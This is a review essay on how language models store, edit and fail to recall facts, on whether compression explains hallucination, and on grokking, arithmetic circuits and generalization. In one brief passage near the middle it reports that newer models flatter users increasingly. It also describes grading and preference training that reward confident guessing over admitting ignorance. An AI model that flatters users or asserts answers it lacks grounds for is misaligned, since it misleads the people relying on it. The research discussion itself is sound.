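The memory account inspired methods for editing facts. The best known, ROME, changes one feed-forward table so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, such as placing the Louvre in Rome. It works very well by a narrow measure. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

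A change to one fact should also change others. If Lionel Messi joins a new team, he probably plays in a different league and lives in a different country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such consequences. They counted only edits that had worked, and only follow-up questions for which the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. The table gives ROME's accuracy on GPT-2, with the musician Prince as the example:

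| Follow-up question after adding a sibling for Prince | Accuracy on questions of this kind |
|---|---|
| Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 26.5% |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9% |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Prince's record label? | 37.7% |
| Who is Prince's mother? (The answer should stay the same.) | 37.6% |

The last row shows that the edits also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. Across all the models and methods that changed weights, average accuracy on the tests was between 38% and 66%.

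Leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that", was much simpler and worked better. On one set of edits, a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights scored 82.5% this way and 48.7% with ROME. The model could work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in its context, just as models can reverse a fact in the prompt that they can't reverse from their weights. Researchers were still looking for better ways to edit weights in 2026, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*.

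### What editing reveals about location

Changing a fact by editing certain weights does not prove that those weights stored it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using a method called causal tracing. They scrambled the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original internal states a few layers at a time to see which ones brought the answer back.

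For 652 facts in GPT-J, the tracing results barely helped predict where an edit would succeed. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. ROME worked well even when tracing placed the fact in a different layer from the one edited. An edit can apparently override a fact at an earlier or later step of the calculation without replacing whatever stored it.

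In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same kinds of methods to grammar. They traced the difference between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those" to two neurons in BERT, locating it as precisely as earlier researchers had located facts. They also found that edited facts often failed to carry over to reversed statements or synonyms. For instance, a model might accept that a dentist treats toothache, but not that a dentist treats tooth pain. They concluded that the feed-forward weights store patterns of word use, and that these patterns are not knowledge.

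The failures with synonyms support this conclusion better than the grammar result does. Rules of grammar and facts about which city is a country's capital are both regularities that help a model predict text, so there is no obvious reason for training to store them differently.

Elhelo and colleagues looked for model components that mattered to one fact in one format. Switching off the components they found for the official languages of countries in a 7-billion-weight model cut accuracy in the chosen format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. They took this as evidence that models encode a fact separately for different formats, which would take more capacity than storing it once. But switching off a component that only passes on a fact stored elsewhere could produce the same result, so the model may store the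 fact once and use different components to retrieve it in each format.

Reasoning before answering seems to use these other routes. In a test of Gemma 2 9B on landmarks, switching off a format's own components cut accuracy by 20% to 72% for direct answers, but by only 12% to 30% for reasoned ones. Switching off another format's components hurt reasoned answers more than direct ones. This may partly explain why reasoning helps models recall facts they can't give directly.

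### Sources and searches

A database can attach a source to each record, but training adjusts the same weights for every document, so a fact in a language model's weights has no link to the page it came from. One solution is to keep the facts outside the model. *KARLA* (Crespin, 2026) describes a model that queries a knowledge base while it writes, so people can trace a fact to its record and correct it without retraining the model. But when Cao and colleagues gave BERT a retrieved passage, accuracy rose, from 34.8% to 64.1%, only if the passage contained the answer, and fell slightly if it didn't.

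A database can also find everyone born in Florence as easily as it finds where Dante was born. Language models usually fail to recall facts in reverse, and they have no list of records to search for a complete answer. A 2026 competition tested a limited form of complete recall. Open models with under 32 billion weights had to name every correct object for a given subject and relation, without search or further training. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), an entry in that competition, found that base models sometimes did significantly better than versions trained to follow instructions, even when both were given sentences to complete. Post-training usually makes a model's knowledge easier to use, but in this case it made some facts harder to retrieve.

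### Stored facts that questions can't reach

Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on biographies of invented people. When each person had one fixed biography, the models could recite the text but answer almost no questions about it, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people. Larger models and longer training didn't help. Accuracy rose greatly when each person had several biographies that varied in wording or sentence order.

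To find out why, the researchers used simple classifiers to read facts from the networks' internal states. After training on varied biographies of each person, they could read nearly all of a person's attributes from the state at the person's name. After training on only one biography per person, the information also depended on the other words. If a biography always gives the birth date and home town before the university, a network can learn to predict the university from the name, birth date and home town together. This works perfectly on the training text but not on a question, which contains only the name.

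Restating a fact adds very little information to the training data, so an ideal compressor would need few extra bits for it. Yet whether a fact is restated determines whether the network can use it. Even reordering sentences or translating them into French helped. Varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one biography, which suggests that the networks had learned a general way of attaching facts to names.

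Mixing questions into the training from the start is an alternative to varied restatement. When the researchers did this with questions about half of the people, the networks correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, although each person had only one biography. Training on the same questions didn't have this effect if the network had already memorized the biographies.

### Turning a model into a database

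Tests such as LAMA cover only the facts their designers thought to ask about. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) introduced GPTKB, which instead takes its questions from the model's answers. A program asks the model for everything it can state about one subject, as triples, then repeats this for each new name that appears. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes the first run, which started from the engineer Vannevar Bush and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million subjects in 27 hours, for $3,500.

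The 101 million statements need little storage. Choosing one of 2.9 million possible objects takes about 21.5 bits, so choosing one for each statement takes about 2.2 billion bits. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 1.1 billion weights could hold them all. The number of bits needed could be much lower, because many of the objects are easy to guess from the subject.

Later versions of GPTKB are more like a real database. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extracted 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 for $14,000 and let people search them with structured queries. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) distinguishes things with the same name, and contains 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million subjects. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) lets anyone extract a knowledge base on a chosen topic from a wide range of models. It cites a proposal that developers publish such extracts with their models, so that outsiders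 can audit what the models output as fact.

Unlike the model, a knowledge base extracted from it gives one answer to each query. People can also search it by subject, relation or object, and correct one record without changing the others. But it records the model's output from a single run, including any guesses, and a different prompt might have produced different triples. The GPTKB paper therefore describes the contents as what a model knows "(or believes)", and as a lower bound on its knowledge.

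Like a database, a language model stores an enormous number of facts in its weights, and people can retrieve many of them without consulting any document. But the model does not store each fact as one record that serves every query. Training rewards it for producing the right words after particular cues, so it may recall a fact after one cue but not after another. Estimates of storage in bits per weight are therefore closer to an upper limit on how many questions a model can answer than to the actual number.

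## Whether lost information explains hallucination

A language model has room for only part of the detail in its training text, and it can't correctly state a detail it has lost. But the loss alone doesn't make it state something false, because it could instead say that it can't answer, as a person who has forgotten a birthday can. An explanation of hallucination therefore has to cover both why the model lacks the fact and why it answers anyway.

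Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026), in *Do You Remember?*, treat the two steps as one. Their position is a stronger version of Chiang's remark that hallucinations are "compression artifacts". Training compresses text into weights, generation decompresses it, and the decompressor has to fill any gaps. They conclude that hallucination is an inherent property of lossy decompression, and that fact-checking treats only the symptoms. They propose the formula

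hallucination ∝ *F* × (1 − *C*)

where *F* is the number of outputs consistent with what the system stored, and *C* measures how much information survived compression. This is a hypothesis rather than a result. Their experiments stored and rebuilt pictures of faces, using an image program that always has to produce some picture. A language model has another option, because "I don't know" is also text.

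### Facts never seen and facts stored too coarsely

In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) calculated the minimum error for a learner with limited memory. They consider *N* questions, each with one of *K* equally likely answers, and no pattern that links one answer to another. A learner sees the answers to *M* of the questions, compresses them into *B* bits, and must then answer a question picked at random from all *N*.

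If the learner never saw the answer, it can only guess, and it will be wrong 1 − 1/*K* of the time. If it did see the answer, its accuracy depends on the number of bits it has per fact, *B*/*M*. The rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits per fact that allow recall with an error rate of *D*:

*R*(*D*) = log₂ *K* − *h*(*D*) − *D* log₂(*K* − 1)

where *h*(*D*) = −*D* log₂ *D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*).

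The formula comes from counting. There are *K*ᴹ possible lists of *M* answers, so storing one exactly takes *M* log₂ *K* bits. If a fraction *D* of the answers may be wrong, one stored list can stand for every list that differs from it in that fraction of places. The term *h*(*D*) comes from the number of ways to choose those places, and the last term from the number of ways to fill them with other answers.

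With 10 possible answers, perfect recall takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits per fact. Recall with 10% errors takes about 2.54 bits, and guessing, with 90% errors, takes none. A 160-bit memory can therefore hold about 48 facts exactly. If δ(*r*) is the lowest error rate possible with *r* bits per fact, the full bound is

error ≥ (*M*/*N*) × δ(*B*/*M*) + (1 − *M*/*N*) × (1 − 1/*K*)

The first term covers facts that the learner saw but stored too coarsely, and the second covers facts it never saw. For 5,000 questions and a 160-bit memory, Wang and colleagues calculate:

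| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Minimum error on facts seen | Minimum error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

As the learner sees more facts, it gets more questions right overall but becomes less reliable on each fact. With 500 facts, an ideal learner can get about 173 right. If it stored 48 exactly and guessed the rest, it would get only about 93 right. A learner scored on right answers therefore does best by storing every fact imprecisely.

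The bound assumes that the learner has to answer. If it could abstain, the learner with 48 exact facts could answer those questions, decline the other 4,952 and never be wrong. In this model, the learner loses facts because its memory is limited, but it gives false answers only because it can't abstain.

### Overloading Qwen3

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models by teaching Qwen3-8B invented facts, each of which linked a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. They left the original weights alone and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights whose size depends on a setting called its rank. The table shows the error rate on facts the model had trained on:

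| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Each fact appeared 20 times in training, however many others there were, yet the error rate rises down each column. Recall therefore depends on more than how often a fact appeared, so facts must compete for the adapter's capacity, and larger adapters can store more of them. Structure also helped, as the theory predicts. The error rate on 8,192 questions was 44.7% when every answer was independent, but 9.1% when all the answers followed from about 820 underlying facts.

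It is less clear that the facts were competing for storage. The largest set of digits contains about 95,000 bits, and even the rank-4 adapter has about 3 million weights, so training probably failed to store the facts while the adapter still had room. Wang and colleagues caution that rank is only a stand-in for *B*, and they don't offer the bound as a complete theory of hallucination. They also marked any reply without a digit as wrong, so the experiment measured lost facts, not how often the model abstained.

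### The memory needed to abstain

Abstaining at the right times also takes memory. The learner with 48 exact facts needs to identify which 48 of the 5,000 questions it can answer. The main bound assumes the learner has that list without storing it, but storing it would take nearly 390 bits, more than twice as many as the answers.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, analyze this cost. In their setting, a model gives a confidence score to each of a vast number of plausible claims. A tiny, random subset of the claims are true, so the model can recognize them only by storing something about them. They prove that if surprisal measures the error, there is one best way to use a limited memory. The model gives every true claim the same high confidence, gives a fraction *q* of the false claims exactly that confidence too, and gives the remaining false claims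 none. With *b* bits of memory per fact,

*q* = 2⁻ᵇ

With 2 bits per fact, a quarter of false claims look exactly like true ones, and with 10 bits, about one in a thousand do. No confidence threshold can separate these false claims from the true ones. Programmers deliberately make the same trade-off in Bloom filters, compact structures that check whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses an item in the set but sometimes accepts one that isn't.

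A model can accept fewer false claims if it also rejects some true ones. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, show that if a model accepts a fraction α of the true claims, the fraction of false claims it accepts is at least

2 to the power −(*b* + *h*(α))/α

With 2 bits per fact, a model that accepts every true claim must accept at least 25% of the false ones. If it rejects half the true claims, it could accept only about 1.6% of the false ones. Abstention reduces hallucination here, but it also means refusing questions that the model could have answered.

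The best argument that compression explains false assertions as well as lost facts is that a model with limited memory can't keep a perfect record of what it knows. Guo and Li tested this by training a small Transformer to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. With one weight per string, the network was as confident in some false strings as in true ones, and it used only about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for the errors it made. Adapters for Qwen3.5-2B came within 14–22% of the minimum on random ID numbers and on the ISBNs of real books.

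However, these networks learned from claims labelled true or false, whereas language models are pretrained only to predict text. Real facts also aren't a random subset of plausible claims. A model could decline to give the birthday of anyone who isn't famous, and that policy would take very little memory.

Real knowledge also contains rules. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model can infer that Carol is Alice's grandmother without storing that fact, but the rule takes up memory. Suppose a model has 10 million bits for a million basic facts. By the bound of Xu and colleagues, if it recognizes all of them, it must also accept at least about 0.1% of false claims. If rules take up 4 million of those bits, the minimum rises to about 1.6%.

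Xu and colleagues trained Transformers of several sizes on family-tree facts of this kind, but with made-up symbols. When they raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 and kept the number of facts the same, models of a given size accepted more false basic facts. Larger models were less affected. The researchers set the acceptance threshold low enough to admit every true fact, so a single badly learned fact could greatly increase the number of false ones accepted.

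### Facts that appear once

A model with unlimited memory would still hallucinate if it had learned only to predict text well. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves this for arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday, assuming the training text contains no errors.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday that appears nowhere else in it. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the birthday statements in further text from the same source will then be new to the model. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things really occur, must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so when it generates such a statement, it is nearly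 always false. In general,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections are small if the training set is large and false claims greatly outnumber true ones. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without one of the proof's assumptions, the bound becomes vacuous when the training set is too large compared with the number of plausible claims missing from it.

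The proof concerns facts the model never saw, so these hallucinations don't come from information lost in storage. Such facts correspond to the second term of Wang and colleagues' bound. The hallucinations even come from compressing well in the lossless sense, because new text will contain birthdays the model never saw, and a model that gave them zero probability would need infinitely many bits to encode them.

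The proof does not explain why a model would invent the kinds of facts that usually appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of published papers. Kalai and Vempala suggested that limited capacity might cause those errors. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that a Stanford study found the newest models almost never invent references. More capacity could explain the improvement, but so could better post-training or web search.

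### Rewards for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to cover prompts and the answer "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also uses the model as a classifier that judges whether statements are valid, on a test where half of them are errors. It shows that a calibrated base model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate on that test, minus small corrections. This more general result covers errors unrelated to memory. For example, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, although the word was in the prompt. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

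Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed table and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it predicts text poorly. Post-training can make a model more like this program, so they needed another explanation for why hallucinations persist afterward.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that grading encourages models to guess. Of ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the other gives only partial credit. On those nine, if an answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If *t* is 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the same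 guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average and the model should abstain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their preferences can reward a model for inventing a plausible answer rather than admitting ignorance.

This argument identifies an incentive but doesn't measure how many hallucinations that incentive causes. It does suggest a remedy that the strong compression claim leaves out, which is to change the scoring. That could reduce false assertions without giving the model more memory.

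### Truth and consistency

A model can also state a falsehood because it accurately stored one from its training text. Compression might filter out such mistakes, because correct answers follow consistent rules while mistakes vary. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training Transformers on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched these frequencies would give the correct solutions 50% of the probability.

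When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights preferred the correct solution 59.0% of the time. When all the errors on a type of problem came from one false rule, the figure was 48.8%, or 49.3% for solutions of equal length. Smaller models did not prefer correct solutions in either case. In a related experiment, where solutions from the false rule outnumbered correct ones by four to one, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

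Comparing the correct solution with only one of the possible errors greatly exaggerates the preference for truth. Random errors take many forms, so each gets only a small share of the probability, and even a model with no overall preference for truth would give the correct solution a higher probability than a single error. By this measure, the same 86-million-weight model preferred the correct solution to a random error 87.4% of the time.

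Compression did not turn out to be the explanation. If training favoured answers with shorter descriptions, a complicated false rule should lose more probability than a simple one. But when Krestnikov increased the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64, the share of the correct solution fell from 55.6% to 51.3% instead of rising. Krestnikov has withdrawn an earlier claim that this share would depend on description length.

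The correct solution's share depended on whether a model could predict the error. In a model with 474 million weights, it was 54.9% when the errors were random and 43.4% when a digit in the problem determined which error appeared. Training therefore gives models little protection against consistent misinformation, and a model that repeats it may not have lost any information from its training data.

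### Recognizing what a model doesn't know

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into simpler features, and found some features that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a particular athlete or film. By changing these features, they could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar subjects, or invent details about subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They found the features in the base model, so chat training had apparently reused an existing mechanism.

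In the second case, the intervention made the model state a falsehood instead of admitting ignorance, without removing any information from its weights. This shows more clearly than the storage experiments do that a model can start asserting falsehoods without losing facts.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 account in which a model refuses by default, and recognizing a name suppresses the refusal. This mechanism could explain why GPT-5.5, which recognized many research papers, sometimes claimed to remember conference decisions that it didn't know.

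Researchers disagree about whether models also have features that mark an invented answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found features for the polite and apologetic wording of refusals, but none for confabulation. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports features linked to particular errors, such as substituted numbers or names.

Guo and Li's ideal model cannot distinguish the false claims it accepts from true ones, but real models seem to have information that they don't fully use. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models' confidence is reasonably accurate on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Without extra memory, those models could decline more of the questions they are likely to get wrong.

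Compression better explains why a model lacks a fact than why it asserts a false one. It explains a false assertion only when limited memory makes a model treat an unfamiliar claim as familiar. If a model has a usable signal that it doesn't know the answer and answers anyway, the cause is more likely how developers trained and graded it. Even for missing answers, compression explains less in the largest models. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, those models' errors came mainly from failing to recall facts they had stored.

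## Whether compression explains reasoning and generalization

Compression might lead to reasoning as well as hallucination. A rule is usually much shorter than a list of its instances, so a model that has to save bits should learn rules, which also apply to cases that weren't in the training data. For example, a table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, while a program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder needs a few hundred at most.

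Pretraining lowers the loss, which doesn't include the bits needed to store the weights. The argument that compression explains generalization therefore needs evidence that training tends to find the shorter description, and that models generalize because of it.

### An invented grammar

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained small Transformers on an invented language with 60 tokens, ten in each of six categories. Every string has a core of five tokens, one each from categories A, B, C, D and E in that order. A token from the sixth category, U, comes before or after the core.

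A model that knows nothing about the language gives all 60 tokens equal probability, so a string costs 6 × log₂ 60 bits. A model that knows only the grammar needs 1 bit for the position of U and log₂ 10 bits for each of the six tokens. No rule can do better, because the tokens within a category are equally likely. Any further saving must come from memory of particular strings. The training data contained half of the 100,000 possible cores, so remembering exactly which ones can save only one more bit:

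| What the model knows | Bits per training string |
|---|---|
| Only that there are 60 tokens | 35.44 |
| The grammar | 20.93 |
| The grammar and which cores were in the training data | 19.93 |

In networks of all three sizes, the number of bits needed to encode training strings and strings with new cores at first fell together toward the grammar's figure of 20.93. The networks were therefore learning the categories from the start, whereas the models of Morris and colleagues began to generalize only after filling their capacity. The smallest network stayed near 20.93 bits. In the two larger ones, training strings later took fewer bits than that and new strings took more.

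In a related experiment, researchers gave networks artificial token vectors that lay between the centres of two categories. Early in training, the predictions shifted smoothly from one category's pattern to the other's as the vector moved between the centres. After very long training, the largest network no longer made the right prediction even at the centre of a category, although it still did fairly well with real tokens.

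The differences between network sizes fit the estimates of storage capacity. A record of which cores were in the training data takes about 100,000 bits, or about 28,000 weights at 3.6 bits each. The three networks had roughly 2,000, 29,000 and 200,000 weights.

The damage would have occurred even if the training objective had counted the bits used for memorization. Each core takes about 2 bits to record, and because it appears in 20 training strings, recording it saves about 20 bits. The shortest total description of this training data therefore includes the list of cores and gives new ones almost no probability. Compression favours storing a rule alone only when the instances repeat too rarely for storing them to save bits. These networks went through their data about 128 times, far more often than pretraining repeats most of its text.

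### Grokking

The classic examples of grokking, the delayed switch from memorizing to a general rule, involve modular arithmetic. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a network that groks modular addition represents numbers as angles and adds them. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Their sum, 420°, is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network does this on several circles at once, each turning at a different speed.

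*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews an explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete. Developers often train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A memorized table needs more total weight for each added example, while a rule needs the same amount however many examples it covers. Above a certain number of examples, the rule needs less weight than the table, so training gradually favors it. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already learned the rule would return to memorizing if trained further on few enough examples, and experiments confirmed this. The result is good evidence for the compression account, because the prediction depends on how much weight the rule needs relative to the table.

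In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks' description length falls as they generalize. The researchers simplified and rounded the weights as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. The compressed size rose while networks memorized and fell as they generalized. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty stayed large and never generalized. Compressing the raw weights showed hardly any of this rise and fall, because noise left over from the random initial weights takes up most of the file. Even the smallest compressed networks were too large relative to their few training examples for their size to guarantee generalization.

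A fall in description length could be a result of learning the rule rather than its cause. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) tested this with effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a table of weights uses. Their Transformers memorized the training data within 250 steps and learned the rule after 6,500 to 21,000. The rank fell fastest about 900 steps after a network learned the rule, whether it learned early or late. Limiting the rank from the start never made the networks learn the rule sooner on average, and limiting the rank of the table of token vectors stopped 15 of 20 networks from learning it at all.

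Rank is only one measure of simplicity, and when a network appears to simplify depends on the measure used. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) cites a measure of how well a network's circuits work together that reaches its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking, on average. A rule that a low-rank network could easily represent may also be hard for it to learn. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a simpler kind of network that learned the rule about as quickly without weight decay, so this penalty on large weights isn't always necessary.

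In larger networks, the evidence is mostly correlational. Yang and colleagues trained image classifiers and calculated their regret, the extra bits a prequential code uses while the network is still learning. This regret had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that language models can keep getting better at later tasks after their training loss has levelled off, and attributes this to the models finding more general structure in examples they have already memorized.

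### Solving puzzles by compressing them

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, used description length as the training objective for CompressARC, a system for solving the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that show the effect of a hidden rule, such as moving every object one cell to the right, and a final pair whose second grid must be filled in. CompressARC trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It searches for a short program that prints all the known grids and may print anything in place of the missing one. If the shortest such program contains the hidden rule, it should fill in the missing grid correctly.

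CompressARC fixes the form of the program to make the search feasible. The program feeds random noise into a network with 76,000 weights, and the network returns probabilities for the colour of every cell. CompressARC adds up the bits needed to specify suitable noise and to correct the network's colours, then uses gradient descent to reduce the total. In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on which side of the grid it is on. By the end of training, the noise encoded almost nothing except the positions of the dividing lines and which colour went with which direction.

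CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with about 20 minutes and two guesses per puzzle. A standard image network, also trained on each puzzle alone, solved 0.75% of the evaluation set. The ARC Prize competition gave the work third place among its 2025 papers and reports that it scored about 4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3, which was pretrained on internet data, scored 87.5% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

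This is the most direct evidence that minimizing description length can produce answers to new problems, but two things weaken it. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand so that rotating, reflecting or recolouring a puzzle doesn't change its description length, and they used the training puzzles to improve the design. The standard image network lacked both this design and the new objective, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The total description length also leaves out the network's weights, which Liao and Gu assume take up little of the program. This assumption is doubtful, because 76,000 weights would take more space than most puzzles even at one bit each.

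### What models compute when they do arithmetic

Chiang cited GPT-3's poor record at five-digit sums as evidence that ChatGPT had only a superficial grasp of its material. Today's assistants are much better at arithmetic and often pass long calculations to a calculator program. Small models still struggle without tools or written working. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems, the hardest of which multiplied a three-digit number by a four-digit one. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

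Qwen3.5-2B's errors were systematic. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, and when it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The other Qwen models showed a weaker version of this pattern, and Llama and Gemma didn't show it.

Studies of models' internal calculations help explain such errors. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that models work out the approximate size of a sum separately from properties such as whether it is even. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three models place numbers along a helix, which records both size and position on a circle. The models add two numbers by combining the numbers' helices into the helix for the sum, much as the grokked networks add angles.

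In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe how language models do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". They examined individual neurons in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J and found that many respond to a simple numerical pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron slightly raises the probability of every answer between 150 and 180. If other neurons favour numbers that end in 8 and numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 fits all three patterns. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

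These mechanisms are more compact than a table of answers but less reliable than the method children learn at school. A table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 takes about 11 million bits, and Llama 3 8B could store about 29 billion at 3.6 bits per weight, so limited storage probably doesn't force models to use these mechanisms. A likelier reason is that many of the sums seldom appear in text, so a mechanism that covers them all lowers the loss more than storing the few that appear often. Learning from other text also helps. Networks that Zhou and colleagues trained only on addition learned to estimate the size of a sum but not its finer properties. They became much more accurate when they started with token vectors from a pretrained model. Such vectors are the kind of shared structure that Sutskever's theory describes.

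### Predicting orbits without gravity

Sutskever also claimed that predicting text well requires understanding the reality behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar claim on planetary motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a Transformer to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

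The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

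A network can predict these orbits without representing force. The simulated planets don't affect one another, so each follows an ellipse, which a few numbers describe completely. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gave the network exact coordinates instead of sorting them into 7,000 bins, and added noise during training. The network fitted ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton, when it received a long history of positions, but calculated forces when it received only the last two. Compression alone therefore doesn't determine which description a network learns. A law of gravity would save bits only where ellipses fail, as they do when planets pull on each other.

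Vafa and colleagues found similar shortcuts in networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong position that had the same legal moves as the true one. This is reasonable compression for a next-move predictor, which receives all the earlier moves as input each time and so doesn't have to keep the full board in its internal state. But it prepares a network poorly for other tasks. Networks that relied less on such shortcuts were better at learning new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

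### Training on correct answers

Much of the reasoning ability of current models comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. A program gives the model a problem whose answer it can check, has the model write many attempts, and adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. This rewards correct answers rather than short codes for existing text, so a correct proof gets the same reward whether its text is likely or unlikely. Compression of text can't explain why o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o, since their pretraining losses are almost the same.

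Compression may still explain how reinforcement learning gets started. If a base model never produced a successful attempt, there would be nothing to reward. The patterns it learned from text make some attempts good enough to reward, but nobody has measured how much of the final ability depends on those patterns.

### Proofs that nobody had written

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found, with Claude, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns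 the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

A blurred copy of the web could not contain a proof that nobody had written, so the result refutes the strongest version of Chiang's analogy, in which a language model can only return a worse version of its training text. In mathematics, the result also meets Chiang's condition for dropping the analogy, that a model's output be as good as its training text.

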